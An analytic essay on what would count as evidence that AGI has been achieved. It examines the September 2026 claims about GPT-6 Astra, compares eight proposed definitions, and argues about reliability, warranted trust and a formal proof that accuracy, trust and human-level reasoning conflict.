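# What Would Show That Artificial Intelligence Has Been Achieved: Trust, Reliability and Verification as Criteria

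## What is claimed when someone says that AI has been achieved

When someone says today that "AI has been achieved", they normally mean artificial general intelligence (AGI). The term usually refers to AI that matches people across most or all cognitive tasks, not just one, such as chess. Researchers have not agreed on a definition of AGI or a test for it, so a listener learns little from the claim until the speaker says what would count as success.

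Two executives made such claims in September 2026. On 3 September OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released a model called GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era" (Axios, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). He also said, "For me personally, I do think we're there" (TechRepublic, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived*). Three days later Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, went further, writing on X that AGI "has arrived" and that Astra had achieved it (Roytburg, 2026, *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*).

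Brockman's claim was the more guarded of the two. He told reporters that AGI had come in bits and pieces, without the single big moment he once expected, and that it was "reasonable" to call Astra the first AGI (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*). In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, he said the model to cross "most people's AGI threshold" might be Astra, its predecessor or its successor. OpenAI made no formal AGI claim in its launch materials, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*.

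Huang dropped the hedges when speaking about a product that his company profits from but did not build. Nvidia invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February 2026 and supplies the chips for its training runs, as The Next Web points out in *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026). Because of this commercial interest, Huang's endorsement adds no independent evidence to Brockman's, though the interest does not make the claim false.

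The AGI Society, which runs a research conference and a journal on the subject, examined both statements a week after the launch. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) found that neither man had specified a definition, a test or a threshold of evidence. The Next Web disagrees about Brockman, saying he used OpenAI's phrase "generally smarter than humans". But in the same outlet's launch-day story, *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026), that phrase is the reporter's, and Brockman is quoted leaving readers to decide whether Astra qualifies. He came nearest to a criterion in the Stratechery interview, where he said the real question was whether a system can learn from its user and adapt to the user's needs. He did not say how much learning would be enough or how anyone would measure it, so the AGI Society's finding holds.

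Huang offered no definition in September, but he had earlier worked with one supplied by an interviewer. In March 2026 the podcaster Lex Fridman asked him how long it would be before an AI could start, grow and run a company worth more than a billion dollars. Huang replied, "I think we've achieved AGI", according to NDTV's *'I Think We've Achieved AGI'*. His example, an app that becomes a sudden hit and fades after a couple of months, met only the easiest part of that definition, and he put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero.

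Some of this vagueness is deliberate. OpenAI's contract with Microsoft no longer depends on the word AGI, and when Brockman was asked whether the company was formally declaring AGI, he called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (Siegler, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term", according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied to Huang within hours that he had given "no evidence and no definitions", according to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*. Anyone who wants to judge the claim therefore has to supply a criterion, and the field has several.

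### How "artificial intelligence" became "artificial general intelligence"

The original aim was already general rather than limited to single tasks. In 1955 John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon proposed a summer workshop at Dartmouth College on what they named "artificial intelligence". They conjectured that people could describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it, and they wanted machines that would use language, form concepts and improve themselves.

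The programs that succeeded were still narrow. Researchers picked tasks that seem to require intelligence in people, especially chess, and many expected a program that could do the task to have wider ability too. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, largely by searching about 200 million positions a second. It could only play chess, and many observers concluded that chess had not required intelligence. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, describes the field redrawing the boundary between people and machines in this way after chess, Go and the first chatbots. This habit is usually called the "AI effect".

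People may change the criterion each time a machine meets it because they want to keep something for themselves. A more respectable reason is that skill at chess is a fair sign of broader abilities in a person, but not in a machine. In a person, it comes with memory, planning and the capacity to learn other games, whereas a machine can play equally well without any of these. On this view, the critics who withdrew the label after Deep Blue were correcting a bad proxy. Their position is still weak in one respect, because a critic who names a criterion only after seeing the result can never lose the argument. The same is true of an enthusiast who never names one.

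By the 1990s, "AI" covered so much software built for narrow tasks that a minority of researchers wanted a separate name for the old goal of building thinking machines. Mark Gubrud used "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 paper on military technology, and Ben Goertzel and Shane Legg brought the term into wider use in the following decade. Goertzel told Musser that anyone who talked about thinking machines in those years was seen as "a nutcase". He considered human-level intelligence an arbitrary point on the way to higher intelligence.

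The term has since come to mean something more demanding. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, complains in the same article that many people now use "AGI" for what he would call superintelligence. He treats generality and level of skill as separate dimensions. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models (programs trained to predict the next word of a text) were general but barely articulate. He and Peter Norvig of Stanford argued in 2023 that AGI was already here. By their usage, AGI had already been achieved three years before Huang's announcement, but if the term means superintelligence, the announcement may be many years early.

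### Eight criteria and what would satisfy each

Alan Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) replaced the question of whether machines can think with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. A machine satisfies the criterion if interrogators cannot pick it out. Turing predicted only that by about 2000 an average interrogator would be right no more than 70% of the time after five minutes. Chatbots have since reached that level in some trials. A machine succeeds at the game by resembling people, including their faults. Turing foresaw that it would have to make arithmetic mistakes on purpose, because accuracy would give it away.

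Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter moved from conversation to goals. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007) they define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and they give the definition a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(μ, π), summed over all environments μ

Here π is the agent and V(μ, π) is the total reward that the agent can expect in environment μ. K(μ) is the length of the shortest computer program that reproduces the environment, so the factor 2^(−K(μ)) gives simpler environments more weight. A higher Υ means more intelligence. Nobody can compute K exactly, and the scale has no mark at which intelligence counts as achieved, so the formula ranks agents in principle but cannot settle whether a particular agent has achieved intelligence. Because V is an expected value, an agent that always does slightly worse than it could can have the same V as one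 that does well nearly always but on rare occasions fails disastrously.

François Chollet objected, in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), that a developer can produce skill at any fixed task with enough training data or built-in knowledge. He instead measures how efficiently a system turns experience into new skills, allowing for what it knew at the start and how unfamiliar the new tasks are. A system would meet this criterion if it learned new tasks from about as little experience as a person needs. He based his ARC-AGI puzzles on this idea, and Astra's most quoted result comes from their third version, though the foundation that runs the test said it was not claiming that Astra is AGI. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, makes a similar point in Musser's article: a truly intelligent system should not need to read the whole internet.

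OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". Business Standard divides this into two requirements: the system must handle many kinds of work, and it must do so without a person directing every step. Showing that a system meets them would take evidence from actual jobs. "Most" is also undefined, and the answer could depend on whether one counts occupations, hours or wages. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, told Information Age that the definition contains a value judgement, since markets and institutions decide which work has economic value, and that it leaves out care, responsibility and ethical judgement. She also objects that OpenAI's other wording, "generally smarter than humans", doesn't specify which humans, at what, or with which tools.

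*Levels of AGI* (2023), by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, replaces the single threshold with a series of levels. An "Emerging" system is about as good as an unskilled person or somewhat better. A "Competent" system performs at least as well as the median skilled adult, an "Expert" system reaches the 90th percentile, a "Virtuoso" system reaches the 99th, and a "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. To qualify for a level as a *general* system, a model must reach it across a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. The levels are based on capability rather than process, so they require neither consciousness nor human-like reasoning.

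"AGI has arrived" could refer to any of these levels, and even specialists can confuse them. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) says Morris and colleagues denied that the systems of the day had reached any level of genuine AGI, but they placed ChatGPT at "Emerging AGI". By their classification, some AGI already existed in 2023, and the open question is which level today's systems have reached.

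*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song, Szegedy and colleagues, 2025) gives a more detailed standard. It defines AGI as a system that can "match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult", and takes its list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence that psychologists built from decades of test results. Each of ten domains is worth ten points, and a system needs all 100 to count as AGI. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27. GPT-5, from 2025, is the latest model with a published score. It scored 57, with full marks for reading and writing and for mathematics, seven points for reasoning and none for storing new long-term memories.

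Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to weighting the ten domains equally. A system that scores 90% on processing speed and zero on long-term memory storage still collects nine points from the two, though he doubts that anyone should call a system generally intelligent if it retains nothing between sessions. GPT-5's total of 57 depends on an average that lets strength in one domain make up for absence in another. A geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, would give GPT-5 a total of zero because it scored zero on memory storage. Reynolds adds that the framework tests each system only once, which leaves open whether the same system would earn the same score again.

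Andrew Ng, who co-founded the Google Brain research group, proposed a test in early 2026 based on doing skilled work. A judge designs several days of tasks that either a machine or a skilled professional could be given, using a computer with internet access and ordinary office software. The tasks might be to train as a call-centre operator and then take live calls, with continuing feedback. The machine passes if it does the work as well as a skilled person would. Developers cannot tune a model to the tasks in advance, because the judge chooses them, and the test lasts long enough for small mistakes to cause serious problems.

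The last criterion is a list. Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, drew up ten tasks for a bet about what AI would be able to do by the end of 2027:

- follow a new film, and explain its plot and characters without inventing anything
- answer questions about a new novel reliably, beyond what the text states outright
- write short biographies free of obvious fabrications
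- learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours
- write persuasive legal briefs with no invented cases
- produce more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description
- write books of Pulitzer Prize quality with little or no human help
- write screenplays of Oscar quality on the same terms
- make scientific discoveries of Nobel Prize quality on the same terms
- turn mathematical proofs written in ordinary language into a form that software can check.

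The AGI Society reports that success at eight of the ten tasks would be strong evidence for the "G" in AGI. Forrester accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts, because Marcus had helped to develop the definition that Hendrycks and colleagues published, yet answered Huang with these ten tasks, several of which look more like tests of superintelligence. Forrester is partly right. Seven of the tasks are within reach of capable professionals and three require prize-winning work, so a system that succeeds at eight must do at least one thing that almost no human being could match. But Marcus and Brundage fixed their list well before Astra existed, and neither Brockman nor Huang can say the same of any of their own criteria.

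| Definition | What would satisfy it | Reliability, trust or checking |
|---|---|---|
| Turing | Interrogators cannot tell the machine from a person | None; deliberate mistakes can help |
| Legg and Hutter | No threshold; more expected reward across more environments | None; the measure is an expected value |
| Chollet | Learning new tasks about as efficiently as people do | None |
| OpenAI's charter | Outperforming people at most economically valuable work | Not named; "highly autonomous" suggests work without supervision |
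| Morris and colleagues | A chosen percentile of skilled adults across most non-physical tasks | Not in the percentiles; knowing when to ask for help counts as a skill |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | 100 points on a profile of ten human abilities | In part; the score for memory retrieval takes invented answers into account |
| Ng | Several days of work to a skilled person's standard | Not named; a judge sets the work |
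| Marcus and Brundage | Eight of ten tasks | Yes; half the tasks rule out errors or inventions, and one produces proofs for checking |

No one in the table makes trust a condition. Marcus and Brundage come closest to requiring dependability, but their list uses "reliably" without setting a numerical threshold, so two judges could watch the same system and disagree about whether it passed.

### How Astra compares with the criteria

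The AGI Society set Astra's results beside this longer history of proposed tests. It lists figures from OpenAI, including 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4 (very hard mathematics problems), 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 (operating a computer), 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam (realistic office tasks) and 41.4% on AutomationBench (workflows of many steps). The scores fall as the tasks come closer to ordinary office work, which makes a claim under OpenAI's charter harder to support, although the tests differ in difficulty and nobody has put them on a common scale. For Turing's game, the Society could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models. Astra has not been directly evaluated on other proposed dimensions of general intelligence.

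It also separates what Astra did from what OpenAI did. Within days of the two statements, the company disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. According to OpenAI, an internal model more capable than Astra produced the proof, and Astra formalised and verified it. Someone who credits Astra with the discovery is attributing the combined abilities of two systems to one.

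Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that because of the word "general", there will probably never be a single test that settles the matter. He is confident that people will find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. One such failure would refute a claim that AI matches people at *all* cognitive tasks, but not a claim that it matches them at *most*. Brockman and Huang committed themselves to neither claim.

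### Performance, reliability, trust and checking

A person deciding whether to hand work to a system, such as a driver who uses a navigation app, needs terms that most of these definitions leave out.

Performance is how often, or how well, a system succeeds on a set of tasks, usually given as one average. If the app brings the driver to the right door on 95 trips out of 100, its performance on those trips is 95%. A benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, measures performance, and the percentages for Astra above are performance figures.

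Reliability is whether a system keeps working as expected across repeated runs, under changed conditions and over time, and how severe its failures are. Suppose two navigation apps each get 95 of 100 trips right. The first app's five failures are wrong turns that could happen anywhere and delay the driver by a few minutes. The second app's failures all happen at night on the way to the hospital, and one of them ends at a closed bridge. A sensible driver would not consider the two apps equally reliable, even though their scores are the same.

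Reliance is acting on a system's output without checking it, as when a driver follows a navigation app's direction to turn left. Trust is the willingness to rely on the system in this way. They often occur together, but either can occur without the other. In a strange city with no map, a driver may rely on an app that she distrusts, and another driver who trusts the app completely may still glance at the road signs from habit. Trust is warranted when the app's record and properties justify it.

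Trustworthiness consists of the properties of the app that would justify a driver's trust, such as current maps, a good record on similar roads and a clear warning when the signal drops, whether or not anyone trusts it. ISO/IEC TS 5723, a vocabulary that two international standards bodies published in 2022, defines trustworthiness as the "ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way". The requirement to be verifiable makes this definition stricter than everyday usage. An app that never fails might be trustworthy in the ordinary sense even if nobody can inspect its record, but it would not meet the ISO/IEC definition. Whether an app meets the definition also depends on whose expectations are considered, since a commuter and an ambulance crew expect different things of a route.

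Verification means using a check independent of the system to establish that an output or the system itself meets a stated requirement. The driver verifies a route when she compares it with a street sign or a printed map. Asking the app to calculate the route again does not verify it, because the same outdated map will produce the same mistake. The effort needed for a check depends on the requirement. The driver can confirm that she has reached the right house by reading the number on the door, but confirming that she took the fastest route would require someone to drive the alternatives at the same hour. A laboratory that tests the app on a thousand roads before release is verifying the system rather than a particular route.

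A system is opaque when people can observe its inputs and outputs but cannot find reasons for the outputs in its inner workings. A driver using a navigation app sees the destination and the route. If the app adds up road lengths and picks the smallest total, an engineer can explain why it chose a left turn. If it uses a neural network to predict traffic, the engineer finds millions of numbers, none of which amounts to a reason for turning left. The app may still be reliable, and a long record of good routes can justify trust in it on roads like those in the record. But neither the driver nor the engineer can tell from the numbers how it will handle a new kind of road.

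## Deciding whether dependability belongs in the criterion

Most of the eight definitions cover what a system can do but not whether anyone can depend on it. Adding dependability, meaning reliability that users have grounds to count on, makes the criterion harder to meet. A system could then fail because of its mistakes even if its best work equalled a professional's. Two groups of academics took opposite sides on this in *Nature* in February 2026, seven months before OpenAI released Astra.

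### The case for judging ability alone

*Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026) answers yes for the large language models of early 2026. It uses a common informal definition of general intelligence, the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. Erika Johnson, who covered the article for the University of California, describes its three tiers of evidence. The Turing-test tier requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert tier requires gold-medal performance in olympiads, doctoral-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific discoveries. Chen and colleagues judge that the leading models have reached the first two tiers, and they do not require the third because few people reach it either.

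This is an inference to the best explanation, in which one collects evidence, compares the hypotheses that might explain it, and accepts the one that explains it best. No single test has to be decisive. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes Chen and colleagues as saying that we infer other people's understanding from conversation, behaviour and problem-solving, not by looking inside their heads. They add that we credit individual people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence than we already have for the models.

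Chen and colleagues discuss dependability only in answering an objection. Language models sometimes state falsehoods with complete confidence, which researchers call hallucination. Chen and colleagues reply that hallucination is becoming less common and would not disqualify a model anyway, since people also have false memories, biases and perceptual illusions, and often assert them confidently. According to Johnson, they also complain that industry leaders demand perfect reliability with profit in mind, and that no individual person meets that standard.

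The reply is a good answer to anyone who demands perfection. A historian who misremembers a date is still intelligent, and a definition that ruled out such mistakes would exclude everyone. But the definition used in the reply already requires some reliability, because "can do" implies more than an occasional success. Someone who returns one serve in a thousand cannot play tennis. The dispute is therefore about how much reliability to require, and of what kind.

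The philosopher Tim Maudlin, commenting at Daily Nous, objects to the inference itself, arguing that an inference to the best explanation has to use all the available evidence, including how the system came about. He can usually tell at a glance whether something in a grocery store grew, but he could no longer trust that glance if he knew that many people had spent a long time making things that look like fruit. Engineers have spent years making models whose output resembles people's, so the same output is weaker evidence of intelligence when it comes from a model. The point extends to reliability. When a person wins an olympiad medal, we can safely assume they have many simpler abilities that the olympiad did not test, such as reading a clock. With a model, someone has to test those abilities separately.

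Maudlin also imagines an enormous table that holds a suitable reply to everything anyone could type. The table would produce the right outputs without being intelligent, and it would be perfectly dependable because it would return the same correct reply every time. Dependability therefore doesn't guarantee intelligence, nor does intelligence guarantee dependability, since a brilliant person can be careless. Anyone who wants dependability in the criterion needs a separate reason for including it.

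### Whether reliability was part of the original meaning

In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, the long version of their reply in *Nature*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus offer a historical reason. Citing Legg and Hutter, Goertzel, and Hendrycks and colleagues, they say that the term AGI originally meant robust, flexible competence across a wide range of environments, and that success on a fixed set of tasks was never enough. New Savanna's *AGI has NOT been achieved* (2026) reports that Capraro put it more bluntly, saying that recent claims replace a definition based on "robustness, generalization, and reliability" with one based on matching human behaviour on benchmarks.

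The history supports only part of this. The original meaning did include generality and the ability to cope with novelty, but the evidence that it included consistency is much weaker. "Robust" can mean that a system succeeds in many different environments, or that it succeeds every time in the same one. Legg and Hutter's formula is an average, so it rewards the first kind without requiring the second, and Hendrycks and colleagues do not require a system to repeat its results.

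The history would not settle the matter either, since a criterion has to suit the decisions people make with it now. Quattrociocchi and colleagues make a better argument near the end of their article. Scientific and public institutions are starting to use these systems in decisions, and people who overestimate a system's abilities may give it trust, responsibility and authority it should not have. If people will treat "AGI has arrived" as permission to rely on a system, the criterion should cover whatever makes relying on it sensible.

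### The evidence from rating news outlets

Quattrociocchi and colleagues argue that good answers can hide poor judgement, and they rely on a study of how models rate news sources. In the study's first version, *Decoding AI Judgment*, Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025) compared three models (Gemini 1.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1) with two organisations that rate news outlets, NewsGuard and Media Bias/Fact Check. They selected 7,715 English-language news sites, split evenly between those that NewsGuard rated reliable and unreliable, and kept the 2,302 that were still active and had enough text on their home pages. Each model received the home page text, with no definition of reliability and no examples. It had to label the outlet reliable or unreliable, state its political orientation and list keywords to justify the verdict.

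The models agreed with NewsGuard on 85% to 97% of the outlets it rated unreliable. They agreed less often on the outlets it rated reliable, and GPT-4o mini labelled 33% of these unreliable. On the 977 outlets that Media Bias/Fact Check had also rated, the models matched more than 90% of its "high" and "low" credibility ratings. They differed on outlets with "medium" credibility. GPT-4o mini called 75% of these unreliable, Llama 66% and Gemini about half.

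All three models also wrongly labelled reliable right-leaning outlets as unreliable much more often than reliable centrist or left-leaning ones. Loru and colleagues repeatedly sampled 40 outlets from each combination of political orientation and reliability rating, so that no group would dominate the result. In their keywords, the models associated unreliable outlets with sensationalism and conspiracy, and reliable ones with neutral language and factual reporting.

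The published version, *The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (Loru, Nudo and colleagues, 2025), covers six models and adds a controlled experiment with people. The participants were not experts and followed the same structured procedure as the models, according to the abstract in The Living Library. Quattrociocchi, who worked on both the study and the reply to Chen, and his co-authors say that people often lowered their confidence or withheld judgement when the evidence about an outlet was mixed. The models tended to give confident verdicts on the same outlets, even when the input stated that the evidence was uncertain. The researchers call this "epistemia", the replacement of real evaluation by text that merely sounds plausible.

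The study gives their argument less support than they suggest. In the first version, the models had to choose between two labels, so a firm verdict on a "medium" outlet is not evidence of overconfidence. The contrast with human caution depends on the later experiment. Sapienza University of Rome's *The illusion of judgement in Large Language Models* reports that the people in that experiment used rhetorical, stylistic and emotional criteria, while the models relied on structural traces and on words associated with reputation or ideology. None of these criteria involves checking facts, so the people were not exemplary investigators either. The three models in the first version are also several generations older than Astra, so we cannot apply their error rates to it.

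The study shows that two judges can agree on most answers while attending to different things. They are likely to disagree when the usual signs are misleading, as they might be with a fraudulent site that copies the sober tone of a local newspaper. We could not predict this disagreement from a high rate of agreement on ordinary sites.

### Errors that can be foreseen and bounded

Chen and colleagues reject the demand that a system never err. A more reasonable demand is that users know beforehand which cases are likely to go wrong, and can limit how many errors there will be or how much damage each can do.

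Suppose two systems each read 1,000 invoices and misread 20. The first marks 50 invoices as doubtful, including all 20 it misread, so a clerk can catch every mistake by checking those 50. The second marks none, so the clerk has to check all 1,000 or let 20 mistakes through without knowing where they are. If the firm requires a person to approve any payment over £500, the second system's 20 mistakes can cost it at most £10,000, but they are no easier to foresee.

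People do reasonably well by this standard. A commenter at Daily Nous points out that a philosophy professor can say roughly where her answers may be weak, and that we could check her warnings against her actual mistakes. With a language model, the commenter says, "this is completely unpredictable". In the comments on Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), another reader describes a test in which the statistician Gary Smith asked models to draw a possum and label a given number of its body parts. The models drew the possum well but placed the labels more or less at random, with "ear" pointing to a foot, for example. A third reader expected engineers to fix this fault within one to three years, but few people would have predicted it from the quality of the drawings.

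In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) expect AI to be a "strange intelligence" that combines superhuman and subhuman abilities in unfamiliar patterns. If they are right, our experience of people is a poor guide to where a machine will fail. But calling its errors "completely unpredictable" goes too far. The political pattern in the news ratings was predictable once Loru and colleagues had measured it. A publisher who knew that GPT-4o mini rated a third of reliable outlets "unreliable" could have an editor check every such rating. How predictable errors are depends partly on the system and partly on how much people have tested it, including by running the same task many times.

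Whether the criterion should require foreseeable errors therefore depends on the claim being made. Someone who claims only that a system has human-level ability needs to show that it succeeds regularly and can warn of its weak spots, as the professor does. Recognising the limits of one's knowledge is a cognitive task, and Morris and colleagues count knowing when to ask for help among the skills in their levels. A claim that a system can work without supervision, as OpenAI's charter implies with "highly autonomous", requires more. No one will be there to catch the system's mistakes, so users must be able to foresee and bound them in advance. *Turing cycles*, a short reply to Chen and colleagues, calls human-level intelligence a "complicated grab bag of abilities" and concludes that the answer to their question may be yes in one sense and no in another. One way to separate those senses is to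 distinguish claims about ability from claims about unsupervised work.

It is fair to hold an AI working unsupervised to the standard of the person who would otherwise do the work. This follows Chen and colleagues' rule that we should not demand more of machines than of people. A commenter at Leiter Reports thinks the rule is too generous, because a model has far more data, memory and energy than any person. He likens it to firing a projectile from a huge cannon, comparing its path with a bird's and announcing that we have achieved flight. His objection is a fair one to calling the performance intelligent, but it matters less to a hospital deciding whether to use a system, because the electricity used to reach a correct diagnosis doesn't make patients worse off.

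### What kind of trust could serve as a criterion

A stricter criterion would require trust itself. Philosophers often mean more by trust than a willingness to rely on something, a distinction Annette Baier drew. A commuter who relies on the station clock is annoyed if it stops, but she may feel betrayed if a friend promised to wake her and didn't bother. Mark Ryan holds that we can rely on AI, as we do on the clock, but cannot trust it. If he is right, trust in this richer sense is useless as a criterion, because every AI system would fail it however well it worked. If he is wrong, a system would have to be capable of betraying someone to pass, which has little to do with whether it matches people at cognitive tasks.

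Katherine Hawley's account of trust is easier to apply. She holds that trusting someone to do something means believing that they have a commitment to do it and relying on them to meet it. Ferrario (2026), in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity in the European AI Act*, builds on Hawley's account and on work by Alon Jacovi and colleagues about when trust in AI is warranted. On Ferrario's account, an AI system is trustworthy if it keeps a set of commitments tied to its intended use. These may cover accuracy and robustness over time, fairness, explanations and access for auditors, and documents state how far the system will meet each one.

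One of Ferrario's cases shows why accuracy alone is not enough. A hospital uses an AI system to sort emergency patients into high and low priority. During an outbreak of respiratory disease, the provider retrains the system overnight for about a month, adds fairness rules and changes how it explains its results. Accuracy stays stable, and the provider insists that it is the same system. But clinicians notice that the explanations have become useless for talking to families, and some stop trusting it. Ferrario's test supports their doubts because the commitments have changed. Unless the original documents allowed for such changes, the hospital now has a different system, which the old certificate does not cover.

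Warranted trust can serve as a criterion because an outsider can compare each commitment with what the system does. Surveying users about their actual trust would not work, since a system could persuade them with fluent writing without deserving their trust. But warranted trust always concerns a stated use, and the "general" in AGI refers to no particular use. A system might deserve trust with invoices but not with emergency patients. Ferrario asks providers to describe the intended purpose in precise, testable terms, even for systems that generate text or images for many purposes. A criterion for AGI that includes trust would have to list uses in the same way. "Welcome to the AGI era" lists none, so Astra's users have no commitment to check.

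### A proof that three strict criteria conflict

It might seem safest to demand everything at full strength: a system that matches people, never makes a false claim and has everyone's trust. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, prove that no system can meet all three demands as they define them:

- **Accuracy.** The system never makes a false claim. It answers each instance of a task correctly or abstains by outputting "don't know". The main text calls this "safety" and the appendix "accuracy", which is the clearer name because the definition does not mention harm.
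- **Trust.** People assume that the system is accurate. They may base the assumption on proofs, on tests or on both, and it may be mistaken.
- **Human-level reasoning**, or AGI in the main text. Whenever a human being has a provably correct solution to an instance, the system can also solve that instance with a probability above zero.

A system fails the last definition if there is even one instance that a person can solve and it cannot. But a system that solves each instance only once in a billion attempts would pass, so the definition requires almost no reliability.

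The proof concerns a task from computer science, deciding whether a program always stops. Panigrahy and Sharan call a program *well-behaved* if it finishes on every input and never runs forever. An AI system, A, receives the text of a program and outputs "well-behaved", "not well-behaved" or "don't know". In the simple version, A always finishes and always gives the same output for the same program. Now consider this program, G:

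```
1   program G:
2       if A(G) = "well-behaved":
3           loop forever
4       else:
5           return 0 and stop
```

Line 2 runs A on the text of G itself. This is possible because a programmer can write a program that reproduces its own text and passes it on as input. The argument then goes as follows:

1. Suppose A outputs "well-behaved". Line 3 makes G run forever, so the output was false. An accurate system makes no false claims, so an accurate A cannot output "well-behaved".
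2. A must therefore output something else. G moves to line 5, returns 0 and stops. So if A is accurate, G *is* well-behaved.
3. "Not well-behaved" would then be false too. The only output left for an accurate A is "don't know".
4. People who trust A assume that it is accurate. From that assumption and the first two steps, they can prove that G is well-behaved.
5. People therefore have a proof for an instance that A cannot solve, and A fails the definition of human-level reasoning.

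Step 4 depends on trust, which lets people conclude that G stops. Without it, they can prove only that G stops if A is accurate. A system can therefore have any two of the three properties but never all three.

The full proof also covers systems that may run forever or give different outputs on different runs. The program now takes two inputs, another program P and a *trace* T, a step-by-step record of a run of A on P. If T records a possible run that ends with A classifying P as well-behaved, the program runs P on the pair (P, T) and returns the word "Not" followed by P's output. Otherwise it returns 0. If A is accurate, this program always stops, because it runs P only when A has correctly found that P stops.

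Suppose there were a trace in which A calls this new program well-behaved. If the program were run on its own text and that trace, it would have to return "Not" followed by its own output, and no finite output is identical to itself with an extra word in front. An accurate A can therefore never call the program well-behaved. Panigrahy and Sharan state this step without the condition that A is accurate, but the step needs it. An inaccurate A could call the program well-behaved, and the program would then call itself forever without returning anything.

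The result also applies to planning, where the task is to find moves that lead from a starting state to a goal, or to prove that none exist. Panigrahy and Sharan turn the steps of a running program into moves and the program's stopping point into the goal. A trusted, accurate system then has to output "don't know" on a planning problem for which people have a short proof that no plan works. They also consider finite networks, where the task is to decide whether a path connects two points. An accurate system could in principle settle such a case, but would need nearly as many steps as the network has points, while the human proof stays short however large the network grows.

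### Why the system cannot assume its own accuracy

People can prove that G stops by assuming that A is accurate, but building the same assumption into A would make A wrong about G. A would go through the steps of the proof and output "well-behaved". Line 2 of G tests for that output, so G would then run forever, making both the output and the assumption false. A could truthfully state that G stops if A is accurate, but that is not one of the three permitted outputs.

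Developers could also train a new system, A′, to handle G correctly. A′ can output "well-behaved" for G without making that answer false, because G runs A, not A′. But someone can then write a new program, G′, that runs A′ in the same way, and A′ has to abstain on it. Panigrahy and Sharan point out that the same problem recurs with each improvement.

The example of A′ also shows that being human gives people no special advantage in this proof. They can solve the instance because G does not depend on *their* answer, and a second AI system that assumed A's accuracy could solve it too. The same problem could be constructed for a person, using a machine that waits for Alice's prediction and stops unless she predicts that it will stop. Bob, who knows that Alice never makes a false prediction, can say that the machine will stop. Alice cannot say so without being wrong, so by the strict definition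 she would fall short of human-level reasoning.

This separates the theorem from a better-known argument by the philosopher John Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that any sufficiently expressive formal system contains true statements it cannot prove. Lucas and Penrose argued that people can see that these statements are true, so human minds can do something no machine can. The usual objection is that people cannot be certain their own reasoning is sound. Panigrahy and Sharan do not need that certainty, because their human proof starts from an assumption about A. They also claim much less, since their theorem does not rule out a machine that equals people in every respect, provided it sometimes makes false claims or people do not assume it is accurate.

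### The version for calibrated systems

Few people expect a system never to be wrong, so Panigrahy and Sharan also prove a result for a weaker requirement. Suppose A can give different outputs on different runs, and let *p* be the probability that it outputs "halts" for a given program. They call A calibrated if, whenever *p* is above zero, the program's actual probability of halting is between *p* − 0.25 and *p* + 0.25. The same rule applies to the output "does not halt". For example, if A outputs "halts" on 60% of runs, that output meets the standard if the program halts between 35% and 85% of the time.

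The new program repeatedly runs A on the program's own text and compares the results with tosses of a fair coin. It uses a statistical procedure that detects whether *p* is above or below one half, with at most a 1% chance of error. The program runs forever if *p* seems to be above one half and stops if *p* seems to be below it.

| How often A outputs "halts" | What the program does | What calibration would require |
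|---|---|---|
| More than half the time | Halts with a probability of at most 1% | More than 25% |
| Exactly half the time | Halts with a probability of at most 10% | Between 25% and 75% |
| Less than half the time, but sometimes | Halts with a probability of at least 99% | Less than 75% |
| Never | Halts with a probability of at least 99% | Nothing, since A never outputs "halts" |

Only the last row is consistent with calibration. A calibrated system can therefore never output "halts" for a program that people can prove has at least a 99% probability of halting. This version requires A itself to finish on every run, which developers can ensure with a time limit.

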